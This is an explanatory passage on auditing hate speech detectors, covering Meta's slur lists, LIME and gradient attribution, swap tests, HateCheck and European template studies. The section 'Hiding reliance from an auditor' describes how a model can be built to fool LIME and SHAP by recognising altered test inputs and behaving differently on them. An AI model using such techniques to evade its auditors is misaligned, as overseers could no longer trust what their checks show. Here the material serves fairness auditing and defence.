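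Applying slur lists to news reports is also difficult. The Board thought Meta should have left the Turkish videos up even if *İngiliz uşağı* had been a slur. Meta's guidance allowed outlets to report a slur only if they added context to raise awareness of it, so a neutral caption was not enough. But journalists often avoid commenting on what they report, and the insult was not the main story here. The Board asked for a separate, public exception for journalism.

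Outsiders cannot tell how often these exceptions fail. In 2024 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish accuracy figures for its hate speech enforcement that can be compared across languages. By June 2026, according to the Board, Meta had built a first version of a new measurement system but had not shared the data.

### Secrecy and consultation

In the South African case, a minority of the Board wanted Meta to publish its slur lists. The majority first wanted to know how the company compiled and enforced them, and whether publication would help people evade the rules. In the Arabic case, the Board asked Meta to explain publicly how it creates, enforces and audits the lists. Two months later, Meta published an explanation but kept the words on the lists secret. It refused to translate its internal guidance for moderators into Arabic, saying that they all read English and that translations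 would lag behind changes to the rules.

The Oversight Board has also repeatedly told Meta to consult the people whom the words target. Meta had already done this in some cases, such as in 2019, when it discussed the k-word with South African civil society organisations. But according to the Board, Meta's consultation on allowing slurs in self-reference included 30 experts or organisations in the Middle East and 16 in Europe, and only two in Africa and one in the Asia-Pacific region, including India.

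After the Polish case, Meta promised to make outside consultation a formal part of its yearly audits. By the end of 2025, it had asked partner organisations in high-risk countries to suggest words to add and planned to consult them about disputed terms, but the audit was unfinished. The Board repeated its advice in the Kenyan decision in December. Meta replied in February 2026, in an update to *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), but addressed only a different recommendation, about helping users avoid violations. Meta said it had already implemented that recommendation, partly through a short course that lets users erase a first strike.

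Asking for new words may help Meta find missing slurs like *murzyn*, but it is less likely to reveal words that should come off a list, like *tugeges*. To find those, outside groups need to see what is already on the list. Meta has said that partners will be able to review the lists early if it proposes significant changes. Partners might still not get to review an old entry that nobody at the company has questioned, which could have happened with *İngiliz uşağı*.

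### Auditing with disputed labels

An auditor who assumes a lexicon's labels are correct can mistake an error in the list for an error in the detector. Suppose a test set contains 200 posts labelled hateful, but 40 of them have that label only because they contain *tugeges*, used there to criticise voters' political loyalty. Detector A flags only the other 160, while detector B flags all 200. Under the original labels, A has a false-negative rate of 20% and B's is zero, so B looks better. If the auditor relabels the 40 posts as harmless, neither detector misses any hate, and B has wrongly flagged 40 posts.

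The mistake is harder to notice if the detector's developers used the same list. A detector trained on Meta's removals from 2022 might learn that *İngiliz uşağı* is hateful, and an auditor using Meta's list from that year would count this as a success. The auditor needs people who know the language to judge the posts without using the list. Each entry should also include the evidence for its label and the name of whoever approved it, so that others can later check whether the reasons still hold.

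Some disagreements will remain after everyone has seen the evidence, as they did over *murzyn*. The auditor can then run the test twice, once with the word labelled as a slur and once as an identity term, and report both results. If a detector seems biased under only one label, readers should know that the finding depends on a disputed label.

The Board decides whether Meta should remove a post or ban a word, so its rulings do not settle how an auditor should label the word either. It accepted that *tugeges* can still be an ethnic insult in some circumstances, but concluded that this did not justify banning every use. A platform's list must either include a word or omit it, but an auditor's lexicon can record both the ethnic insult and the political one, with examples of each.

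## Checking which words drive a detector's decisions

An auditor can check whether a detector relies on group names by measuring each word's influence with LIME, an attribution method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME needs only the detector's scores, so it also works on detectors whose inner workings are secret.

### LIME on a three-word sentence

Suppose a detector flags every text that scores above 0.5, and it scores the harmless sentence "Muslims love football" at 0.55. To find which word is responsible, LIME deletes words at random and records the detector's score for each shortened version. The scores in this table are invented.

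| Version | Detector's score | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims love football | 0.55 | 1 |
| Muslims love | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Muslims football | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| love football | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Muslims | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| love | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| football | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Versions that keep more of the sentence get more weight, because the aim is to explain this decision and not the detector's behaviour in general. LIME then looks for a simple formula that roughly reproduces the scores. The formula starts from a constant $b$ and adds a fixed amount $w_i$ for each word $i$ that is still present. LIME chooses the amounts that make this sum as small as possible:

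$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z)-b-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the detector's score for version $z$, $\pi(z)$ is that version's weight, and $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it.

For the scores in the table, the constant is 0.11. "Muslims" gets 0.52, "love" gets −0.08 and "football" gets almost zero. With the constant, these add up to 0.56, close to the real score of 0.55. The group's name caused the flag, since without it the sentence would score far below the threshold.

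The formula is only an approximation. In this example, "love" lowers the score by 0.10 when "Muslims" is present and has no effect otherwise. LIME can't represent that difference because it gives each word a single weight, which for "love" is −0.08. This is a weakness for hate speech, where the meaning of one word often depends on another.

A post of 24 words has nearly 17 million possible versions with words left out, so LIME tries only a sample of them (5,000 by default in the standard software), and two runs can give somewhat different answers. Many of the versions are also gibberish, and the score that a detector trained on real posts gives "Muslims football" may be a poor guide to how it treats real sentences. SHAP, which Hartmann and colleagues used on commercial services, also leaves words out, but it averages each word's effect over different combinations of the other words.

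### The HATELEXICON audit

LIME explains one decision at a time, so an auditor averages each word's weight over all the posts that contain it, then looks up the words with the highest averages in a lexicon.

Maronikolakis and colleagues did the first part of this for XTREMESPEECH, their collection of hostile posts. They had trained mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, to judge how extreme the posts were. For each country, they listed the ten words with the highest average weight among those that occurred at least five times. Annotators then had to go through the lists by hand. In the later HATELEXICON paper, Maronikolakis and colleagues replaced this step with a lookup in the lexicon, and found these matches:

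| Country | Slurs in the top ten | Identity terms in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5 | 0 |
| Germany | 1 | 4 |
| India | 2 | 5 |
| Kenya | 1 | 3 |

They concluded that the model relies heavily on group names as well as slurs, and that this could lead to the removal of harmless posts that mention those groups. They call the reliance on group names "erroneous behavior" that the lexicon helps to reveal.

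The audit can't support the claim about harmless posts, because XTREMESPEECH doesn't contain any. Annotators judged all 20,297 passages extreme, labelling 13,031 "derogatory", 4,901 "exclusionary" (calling for or implying the exclusion of a vulnerable group) and 2,365 "dangerous" (likely enough to trigger harm). The researchers left out neutral text partly to limit the annotators' workload and partly to work on the harder problem of telling degrees of extremity apart.

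So none of mBERT's three labels meant "harmless". A high weight for "Muslims" shows that the word pushed the model towards one degree of extremity and away from the others. The published list doesn't show which degree, so the word may even have pushed the model towards a milder label.

Relying on group names probably wasn't an error in this task either. The annotators had to label attacks on politicians, the media or the state as derogatory, to protect political debate. They could use the other two labels only for posts that threatened vulnerable groups. Anyone applying these rules has to work out whom a post attacks, and a name is good evidence of that. Half of the German top ten words refer to politics: *Merkel*, *Merkels*, *Politiker*, *Grünen* (the Green party) and *Regierung* ("government"). These words probably helped the model for the same reason *Juden* ("Jews") did.

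The Indian list gives the best reason to suspect bias. "Hindu" and "Hindus" are among the ten most frequent words in all three categories of Indian posts, but the ten words with the highest weights include neither of them, while four forms of "Muslim" are on that list. The model therefore seems to react to mentions of Muslims in particular, not to any mention of religion. It may have learned this from the data, since most of the Indian posts that target a group attack religious minorities. The audit doesn't show whether the model would react the same way to a harmless post.

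### Counting words and matching them

The analysis treated the four forms "muslims", "Muslim", "muslim" and "Muslims" as separate words. The fifth Indian identity term is "Rohingyas", the name of a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar. A count of five suggests that the model relies on the names of many groups, when the evidence concerns two. But it's reassuring that four separate averages agree about the same group. An auditor could merge the forms for the count and still report their separate weights.

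Splitting Hindi text into words may have caused a more serious problem. One of the Indian top ten is a single letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, and is probably a fragment of a longer word. By default, the LIME software splits text at any character that the Python programming language doesn't class as a letter, digit or underscore, including many Devanagari vowel signs. The only other Devanagari entry in the top ten, the word for "fear", has no vowel sign. If the researchers used the default setting, LIME would have broken up most Hindi slurs before scoring them, and the list would understate reliance on slurs.

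The Kenyan matches are harder to interpret. Only two of the ten words, *luo* and *kikuyu*, are plainly names of ethnic groups, so the third identity term must be one outsiders wouldn't recognise. Four more are general insults: "stupid", "idiot" and two Swahili words for foolishness. The count includes only one slur, so it leaves out at least three of these insults. A reader who saw only the counts would think the model mostly ignored insults in Kenya.

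LIME also explains both correct and mistaken answers, and this model made many mistakes. On the Indian test posts, it scored 93 out of 100 for recognising derogatory posts but only 4 for exclusionary ones, and it scored zero for exclusionary posts from Brazil. More than 93% of the Brazilian passages were derogatory, so the Brazilian list may mostly show which words appeared alongside the model's usual answer.

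The same people may have made both the dataset and the lexicon, which would make the matches less surprising. Fact-checkers chose the posts in XTREMESPEECH, and if they also wrote the lexicon, they would think first of the words that had struck them in those posts. A list by other people from the same countries might match fewer of the top words.

Maronikolakis and colleagues also examined how training changed the way mBERT represents words. The model turns each word into a list of numbers. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, and runs from 1 if they point in the same direction to −1 if they point in opposite directions. The 2023 preprint gave similarities between 1.85 and 2.54, which are impossible. These may have been distances, since the researchers took higher values to mean more change.

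The version published in March 2024 keeps the same text but reports similarities between 0.19 and 0.25, which are possible values. Kenyan slurs still changed the most, with a similarity of 0.19. But Kenyan group names, at 0.22, changed no more than the most common everyday words. Indian group names, at 0.25, changed less than random words, at 0.21, whereas in the preprint they had changed slightly more. Because the differences are so small and have no margin of error, the analysis provides very little evidence about group names.

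The basic method is still worth using because looking words up in a lexicon costs less than paying annotators. To test for over-flagging, the auditor needs a detector that can label a post harmless and a set of harmless posts about each group. The auditor should then average each name's weight towards "hateful" over those posts only. Running the same calculation on names of groups that rarely face abuse would show whether the detector treats some names differently from others.

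### Predicting unfair decisions

Even a well-designed audit depends on whether attribution scores are a good sign of bias. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this for hate speech detectors in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They also prompted three small language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to do the same.

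Each comment named a group defined by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim). The researchers left out comments that insulted a group with a slur, since a slur is a reasonable basis for labelling a comment toxic. The comments came from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and the results were similar on both. Both datasets draw on the same defunct commenting platform for news sites, so the agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

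For each comment, the researchers calculated how much the decision relied on identity terms, which for gender included words such as "she". An attribution method gives every word $j$ a score $a_j^c$ for its contribution to label $c$. If $T(x)$ is the set of identity terms in comment $x$, the reliance score is the largest contribution among them, whether positive or negative:

$$r(x,c)=a_{j^*}^{c},\qquad j^*=\underset{j\in T(x)}{\arg\max}\,|a_j^c|$$

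They compared this with a measure called individual unfairness, which shows how much the detector's output depends on the group named. Let $g$ be the group that the comment names, $G$ the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ the same comment with group $g'$ named instead. If $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability the detector gives to the label it chose for the original comment, then

$$\text{IU}(x)=\left|\,f_{\hat y}(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f_{\hat y}\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

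Suppose a detector labels a comment about Muslims toxic with a probability of 0.80. The probability falls to 0.60 if the comment names Jews instead and 0.50 if it names Christians. The average for those two groups is 0.55, so the unfairness is 0.80 minus 0.55, or 0.25. The formula can miss bias when there are more than two groups. If the probabilities for Jews and Christians were 0.95 and 0.65, their average would be 0.80 and the unfairness would be zero, even though the detector treats the three groups differently.

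Individual unfairness is the result of a swap test, so Wang and colleagues were testing whether attribution scores could predict which comments would do badly in one. They tried 16 variants of common methods, including the KernelSHAP version of SHAP but not LIME. For each variant, they calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table gives some of the results for race on Civil Comments.

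| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best results for BERT are good enough to be useful, but those for Qwen3-4B are much weaker. At a correlation of 0.32, reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. The figures may also slightly overstate how well the methods work. The researchers calculated a correlation for each combination of group and label and averaged the absolute values, so a method would be rated well even if it gave its lowest scores to the most unfair decisions.

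### Why some methods did better

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how much the detector's output changes. It is similar to a swap test, which replaces the word instead. If hiding "Muslim" changes the output a lot, replacing it with "Christian" often will too. But if a detector reacts equally strongly to every group's name, hiding the name can change the output a lot while swapping it changes little.

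Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each number. To get one score per word, an auditor can average these responses or take their overall size, known as the L2 norm. If a word has only two numbers, with responses of 0.3 and −0.3, the L2 norm is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}\approx 0.42$, but the average is zero, which suggests that the word doesn't matter.

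Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of averaging to the difficulty of working out whether a word pushed the output up or down. The L2 norm and attention (how much the model draws on each word while processing the text) avoid this difficulty because they ignore direction. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the L2 norm to do better. If $e$ and $e'$ are the lists of numbers for the old and new group names, then a swap changes the output by roughly

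$$f(x')-f(x)\approx \nabla f\cdot(e'-e)$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. If the gradient's L2 norm is close to zero, this change must be small, whichever name the auditor puts in. An average close to zero guarantees nothing of the kind. The approximation is rough, because two group names can be far apart in the model's representation, but it helps explain why the same gradients gave 0.50 in one form and 0.06 in the other.

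KernelSHAP is the method in the table most like LIME, because both delete words and fit a weighted formula. Its poor results are a warning for audits like HATELEXICON's, but they may be partly due to how the researchers ran it. KernelSHAP took 0.14 seconds per comment on BERT, compared with 0.33 for occlusion, which runs the detector once for every word or part of a word. If each run took about as long for both methods, KernelSHAP tested fewer versions of a comment than the comment had words, which is too few to separate the words' effects. LIME with thousands of versions might do considerably better.

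Auditors often choose an attribution method for its faithfulness, meaning how well its scores reflect what the model used. A common test is to hide the highest-scoring words and measure how far the model's confidence drops. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the model's layers, did best on this test for BERT. Its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40, compared with 0.62 for attention, which did much worse on faithfulness. The faithfulness test considers every word in a comment and removes some of them, whereas unfairness depends on replacing a particular word.

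Wang and colleagues also tested an incomplete list of identity terms. They measured gender unfairness with 222 words for each gender but calculated reliance using only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", and the results barely changed. This is encouraging for auditors with short lexicons, but pronouns are an easy case because they are much more common than the names of small groups such as the Tiv.

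In a small study, six annotators looked at the attribution scores for 48 comments about race and rated how biased each decision seemed. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with actual unfairness when they saw unsigned occlusion scores, and 0.34 when the scores were signed. The L2 version of another gradient method was rated the easiest to interpret, but its correlation was only 0.12, so an explanation that people find clear may not help them find bias.

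### Choosing between detectors

A company with several detectors might want to choose the one that relies least on group names. Wang and colleagues tested this approach with seven versions of BERT, six of them trained in ways meant to reduce bias, and with four prompts for each language model. They ranked the detectors by their average reliance on group names in a set of validation comments, then compared this ranking with how unfair the detectors were on separate test comments.

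None of the attribution methods was consistently as good as measuring unfairness directly on the validation comments. For the language models, direct measurement put the prompts in the right order, but there were only four prompts, so this is limited evidence. Direct measurement also usually takes less computation than attribution scores, so there is little reason to use attribution scores for this purpose.

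The researchers suggest that training a detector to be less biased also changes its attribution scores, which makes scores from different detectors hard to compare. Even if the scores were comparable, a detector could rely little on group names and still be unfair. For example, one detector might add 0.30 to a text's hate score for any religious group's name, while another adds 0.10 for "Muslim" and nothing for "Christian" or "Jewish". The second relies less on names, but only it treats the groups differently. The earlier correlations largely avoid both problems because they compare decisions by the same detector about the same group.

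Average reliance predicted differences in error rates between groups no better than chance, and unfairness on the validation comments didn't predict them either. To find out whether a detector wrongly flags more posts about one group than another, an auditor has to count its errors on posts about each group.

### Asking a language model whether it was biased

Attribution takes some technical skill, and it would be easier to ask a language model whether its decision was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this with 4,000 decisions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race. They asked both Qwen3-4B and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, whether stereotypes or racial bias had influenced each decision. They also asked both models to pick the five words that had mattered most, and counted a decision as suspect if any of those words was an identity term.

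The comparison set is the half of the decisions with the highest reliance according to the L2 gradient method. The last two columns give average unfairness in percentage points.

| How decisions became suspect | Number | Suspect decisions | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B said there was bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B said there was bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B picked an identity term | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
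| GPT-OSS-120B picked an identity term | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2 (top half) | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's own judgement was misleading, since the decisions it called biased were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but still missed much of the bias. Almost all the unfairness was in the half of the decisions that the gradient method flagged. However, the method would flag half even if the detector were perfectly fair, so it can show an auditor where to look for bias but not whether there is any. Both language models date from 2025, and stronger ones may be better judges, but a careful auditor would still check a model's account of its own reasoning against its behaviour.

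### Training a detector to rely less on names

Developers can also use attribution scores during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity terms, much like the one that Kennedy and colleagues had used earlier:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures the detector's mistakes, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is its average reliance on the identity terms in a comment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried several strengths and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

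The penalty consistently narrowed the gap between groups in missed toxic comments. With one gradient method, BERT's gap between comments about Black and white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%. But the gap in false-positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even though the researchers had considered that gap when choosing the strength of the penalty. A developer worried about over-flagging might reasonably prefer the original detector.

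Counterfactual data augmentation, a different approach, had even more lopsided results. It copies training comments, changes the group each copy names, and keeps the label the same, so that the detector learns to ignore which group a comment names. For race, it cut BERT's average unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the gap in false-positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points and the gap in false-negative rates rose from 10 to 18, possibly because comments about the two groups differ in other ways and the detector came to depend more on those differences.

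A one-sentence instruction not to rely on stereotypes or biases reduced unfairness in all three prompted language models, for race, gender and religion. When the researchers gave Qwen3-4B this instruction about religion, its average unfairness fell from 3.3 to 1.7 points, and its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.5%.

Combining the penalty with counterfactual data augmentation brought average unfairness close to zero. The researchers don't give the accuracy of these combined versions. Accuracy matters here because a detector that gave every comment the same score would also have zero unfairness.

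### Hiding reliance from an auditor

Penalizing attribution scores during training can also make a detector look fairer than it is. A gradient shows only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Training can make the output almost flat around the numbers that represent "Muslim", which brings the gradient close to zero, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" is a much larger change and can still alter the output a lot. The detector may also rely instead on related words, such as "mosque", that aren't on the auditor's list.

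A dishonest developer could deliberately hide which words a detector relies on. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can learn to give little attention to certain words while still using them. In the same year, Slack and colleagues found a way to fool LIME and SHAP, which both test a model on altered inputs. These inputs look different from real ones, so Slack's team built a model that recognised them and applied an unbiased rule to them, but a biased rule to everything else. They worked with tables of data about people, but the method could also work on text, since an altered input such as "Muslims football" doesn't look much like a real post.

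Wang and colleagues checked whether their own penalty had concealed bias in this way. They again measured how well reliance tracked unfairness, this time in the versions of BERT trained to be less biased about race. Attention had become much less informative, especially when the penalty was based on attention. Occlusion and most L2 methods worked about as well as before. Dimanov and colleagues had earlier been more pessimistic, probably because they looked only at the size of the attribution scores. After such training, the scores can shrink but still be highest for the most unfair decisions.

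The results from Wang and colleagues are reassuring about honest developers, but they don't show that occlusion would catch a detector built to fool it, because the team was trying to make its detectors fairer. An auditor can make cheating harder by using a different attribution method from the developer's and not announcing it in advance. Replacing group names in ordinary sentences is even harder to evade, because the altered sentences look like other posts.

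## Swapping the group name in identical sentences

A swap test changes the group named in a sentence, keeps every other word the same, and compares the detector's outputs. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tried this on a toxicity classifier they had trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

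They call the principle behind the test counterfactual token fairness. A detector satisfies it if replacing one identity term with another never changes the score by more than some small amount. To measure how far a detector falls short on a sentence $x$, they average the change in score over all the swapped versions:

$$\text{gap}(x)=\frac{1}{|S(x)|}\sum_{x'\in S(x)}|f(x)-f(x')|$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of swapped versions and $f$ is the detector's score. For the sentence about gay people, the four changes are 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 and 0.94, so the gap is 0.78. The sentence about straight people has a gap of 0.42, even though the detector scores it about right. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so a large gap shows that the name affects the score but not which version the detector gets wrong.

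A gap of zero can also mislead. Garg, Perot and colleagues trained another version of the classifier with every identity term replaced by the same placeholder. Swapping those terms could no longer change the score, so the gap was zero. But this version gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so it wrongly flagged both.

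### When the correct label changes too

The test assumes that the correct label is the same whichever group the sentence names. This holds for "Some people are gay", which is harmless with any group in it, but not for "That's so gay", because people use "gay" as an insult and don't use "straight" that way. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a hateful post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hateful if it names Hispanics, but the researchers argue that the label changes if it names women. A swap test would count a much lower score for the version about women as bias, even though the lower score is correct.

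In other cases, people can reasonably disagree about the label. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, think a fair detector should rate "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as equally hateful. Both sentences insult a whole nationality, but only the first repeats a prejudice against a minority in the Netherlands. Garg, Perot and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores can harm the more vulnerable group. The label depends on whether "hateful" describes only a sentence's wording or also the harm it is likely to do, and an auditor should decide that before running the test.

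Garg, Perot and colleagues dealt with the problem by concentrating on short, harmless comments. They reasoned that a stereotype usually makes only one version of a sentence toxic, so if the original is harmless, most of the swapped versions will be too. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a harmless comment about "black power" that becomes one about "white power".

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues filtered swaps with GPT-2, a language model that can estimate how probable a sentence is. If a sentence becomes less probable when another group's name replaces the original, it may depend on a stereotype about the original group, so the filter discards that swap. To check this, the researchers hid the original name in 500 posts where it was the most probable of the 77 on their list. Three annotators, all co-authors, picked the right name from four options 75% of the time. When they had to choose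 the better of two swaps, they agreed with the filter only 63% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. The filter seems to work for strong stereotypes but to be less reliable in subtler cases.

Training a detector to give swapped sentences equal scores can cause errors when the swap changes which label is correct. Garg, Perot and colleagues trained a detector this way. Of the toxic comments that named a group, the new detector missed 83 that the old one had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had a swapped version that deserved a different label. The new detector correctly labeled 20 comments that the old one had got wrong, but none of these had such a swapped version.

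### From simple templates to HateCheck

Auditors can avoid much of this trouble by writing sentences in which the group shouldn't matter. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, did so after early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". They put 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am [group]" and "I hate all [group]", which produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Instead of comparing scores sentence by sentence, they compared each term's error rate with the overall rate:

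$$\sum_{t\in T}|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t|$$

$T$ is the set of terms, and $\text{FPR}_t$ is the false-positive rate for sentences containing term $t$. The team calculated the same sum for missed toxic sentences.

Their remedy, adding harmless Wikipedia text about the affected groups, cut the first sum by 29%, while adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised it by 5%. The improvement therefore came from showing the classifier harmless uses of the groups' names, not simply from more data.

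In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built a broader test and checked its labels, which Dixon's team had not done. They chose 29 kinds of sentence to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen are hateful, including threats, slurs and insults with altered spellings. The other eleven are harmless but resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" or a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it. The templates cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

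Five trained annotators labelled each sentence. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed it and every other sentence made from the same template, so that no group would lose more sentences than another. This left 3,728 sentences, most of them from 421 templates that have one version for each group. The table shows how often four detectors labelled those versions correctly.

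| Detector | Women | Disabled people | Range for the other five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first training set | 35% | 71% | 69–74% |
| BERT, second training set | 52% | 37% | 59–74% |
| Perspective API | 81% | 80% | 80–81% |
| SiftNinja | 23% | 23% | 26–28% |

The two BERT models had the same design but learned from different collections of tweets, which probably explains why they did poorly on different groups. The commercial services treated the groups almost equally but still made many errors. SiftNinja missed 91% of all the hateful sentences in HateCheck, and Perspective wrongly flagged 46% of the positive statements about groups, such as "I love [group]". Röttger and colleagues caution that passing one of their tests shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness, and that it may do worse on real posts.

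HateCheck is entirely in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages but leaves out the sentences about reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

### Tests in German, Italian and Dutch

In *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) tested detectors in English, German and Italian. Most detectors in use are proprietary, so the agency built its own, three for each language. The first type classified posts only by which words they contained. The second added word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, learned from other text, that represent words' meanings. The third was a fine-tuned language model. All nine were built to detect "offensive" speech, a broader category than hate speech.

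The researchers filled nine templates with identity terms and varied the verbs and adjectives so that about half of the sentences were offensive. This gave more than 7,300 sentences in English. The German and Italian sets were twice as large because they used both masculine and feminine forms. One template was "I am [group]". The table gives the probability that this sentence was offensive, averaged across the three detectors for each language.

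| Group | English | German, feminine | German, masculine | Italian, feminine | Italian, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 72% | 21% | 23% | 90% | 78% |
| Jewish | 33% | 19% | 18% | 47% | 67% |
| Christian | 5% | 18% | 21% | 43% | 34% |
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% | 18% | 30% | 30% |

These averages don't show how widely the detectors disagreed. Two of the English detectors gave "I am Jewish" a probability below 10%, but the one built on a language model gave it 86%. The English figure for Christians may be low partly because "I am Christian" can also be a man giving his name.

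Of the harmless English sentences, the detectors wrongly flagged 60% of those about Muslims, 51% of those about gay people and 38% of those about Jews. They missed about 11–20% of the offensive sentences about these three groups, compared with around half for most other groups. The association that made them flag "I am Muslim" also helped them catch attacks on Muslims, so weakening it could let more abuse through.

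The groups with the highest false-positive rates differed by language. In German, the rate was highest for refugees, and one detector flagged nearly every sentence that mentioned them. In Italian, the detectors wrongly flagged between 66% and 85% of harmless sentences about Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians. A German list without refugees would have missed the most extreme result.

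The effect of grammatical gender on false positives depended on the type of detector. The simplest detectors had almost the same false-positive rate for masculine and feminine terms. Detectors with word embeddings wrongly flagged masculine terms more often than feminine ones (26% versus 17% in German, 63% versus 55% in Italian). The language models wrongly flagged feminine terms more often (17% versus 14% in German, 40% versus 27% in Italian). Because the pattern is the same in both languages, the differences probably come from the embeddings and language models rather than from the posts that FRA used for training.

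Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The German detector with word embeddings labelled only 53% of the test sentences correctly, barely better than guessing, and its results changed a lot when the researchers retrained it. The 13-point difference for the Italian language model is better evidence, although that detector labelled only 68% correctly. Even the best English detector fell from 94% accuracy on real tweets to 76% on the invented sentences. An error rate from templates is therefore a poor estimate of how often a detector makes mistakes on a platform.

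Grammar causes a different problem in Dutch. Bauer and colleagues compiled 85 terms for the Netherlands, including Moroccans but not Sikhs, who are rarely the subject of hate speech there. They translated 34 short templates from Dixon's team, such as "hug [group]", and put every term into each one. Some of the resulting sentences must be ungrammatical because the list mixes nouns and adjectives. For example, the noun *Nederlander* ("Dutch person") fits after "hug", but the adjective *Nederlands* does not. A detector might respond to the broken grammar as well as to the group.

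The researchers compared labels instead of scores. They found an average gap of 0.36 on the harmless templates and 0.11 on the toxic ones, which appears to mean that 36% and 11% of swaps changed the label. On the harmless templates, the gap was largest for ideologies (0.46) and sexuality (0.43), but only 0.07 for gender.

They then retrained the detector on real posts in which they had swapped the groups, using four methods. The gap on harmless templates fell almost to zero, but on toxic templates it rose to between 0.20 and 0.32. The researchers suspect that unrealistic sentences in the new training data caused the increase. For example, the Dutch idiom *iemand zwart maken*, literally "to make someone black", means to discredit someone. One method treated "black" as a group's name and produced "to make someone white", which makes no sense in Dutch.

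### Four language models on the same sentences

In September 2026, Wang and Song updated the swap test by running HateCheck on four prompted language models. Each model returned a label, a confidence score and a short reason. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts a model catches and the share of harmless texts it lets through. A company choosing a detector on that score alone might think any of the four was good enough.

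To find out whether a group's name changed the label, Wang and Song used only the 421 templates with a version for every group. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. For each group, they calculated how much more often the model made a mistake about it than about the other groups in the same template:

$$\text{excess}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(m_{t,g}-\bar{m}_{t,\text{others}}\big)$$

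Here $n$ is the number of templates, and $m_{t,g}$ is 1 if the model mislabelled template $t$ when it named group $g$, and 0 otherwise. $\bar{m}_{t,\text{others}}$ is the average of $m$ over the other groups in that template. On hateful templates, the result measures how much more often the model misses hate when the sentence names group $g$ than when it names other groups. On harmless templates, it measures how much more often the model wrongly flags the sentence as hateful.

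An invented example with three groups and four hateful templates shows how this works. A 1 means that the model missed the sentence.

| Template | Women | Black people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess | +0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |

In template 1, the model missed only the sentence about women, so women's excess is 1. In template 2, it missed the sentences about women and Black people. The average for the two other groups is 0.5, so women's excess is 0.5. The last two templates add nothing, so the total is 1.5. Dividing by four templates gives 0.375, or 37.5 percentage points.

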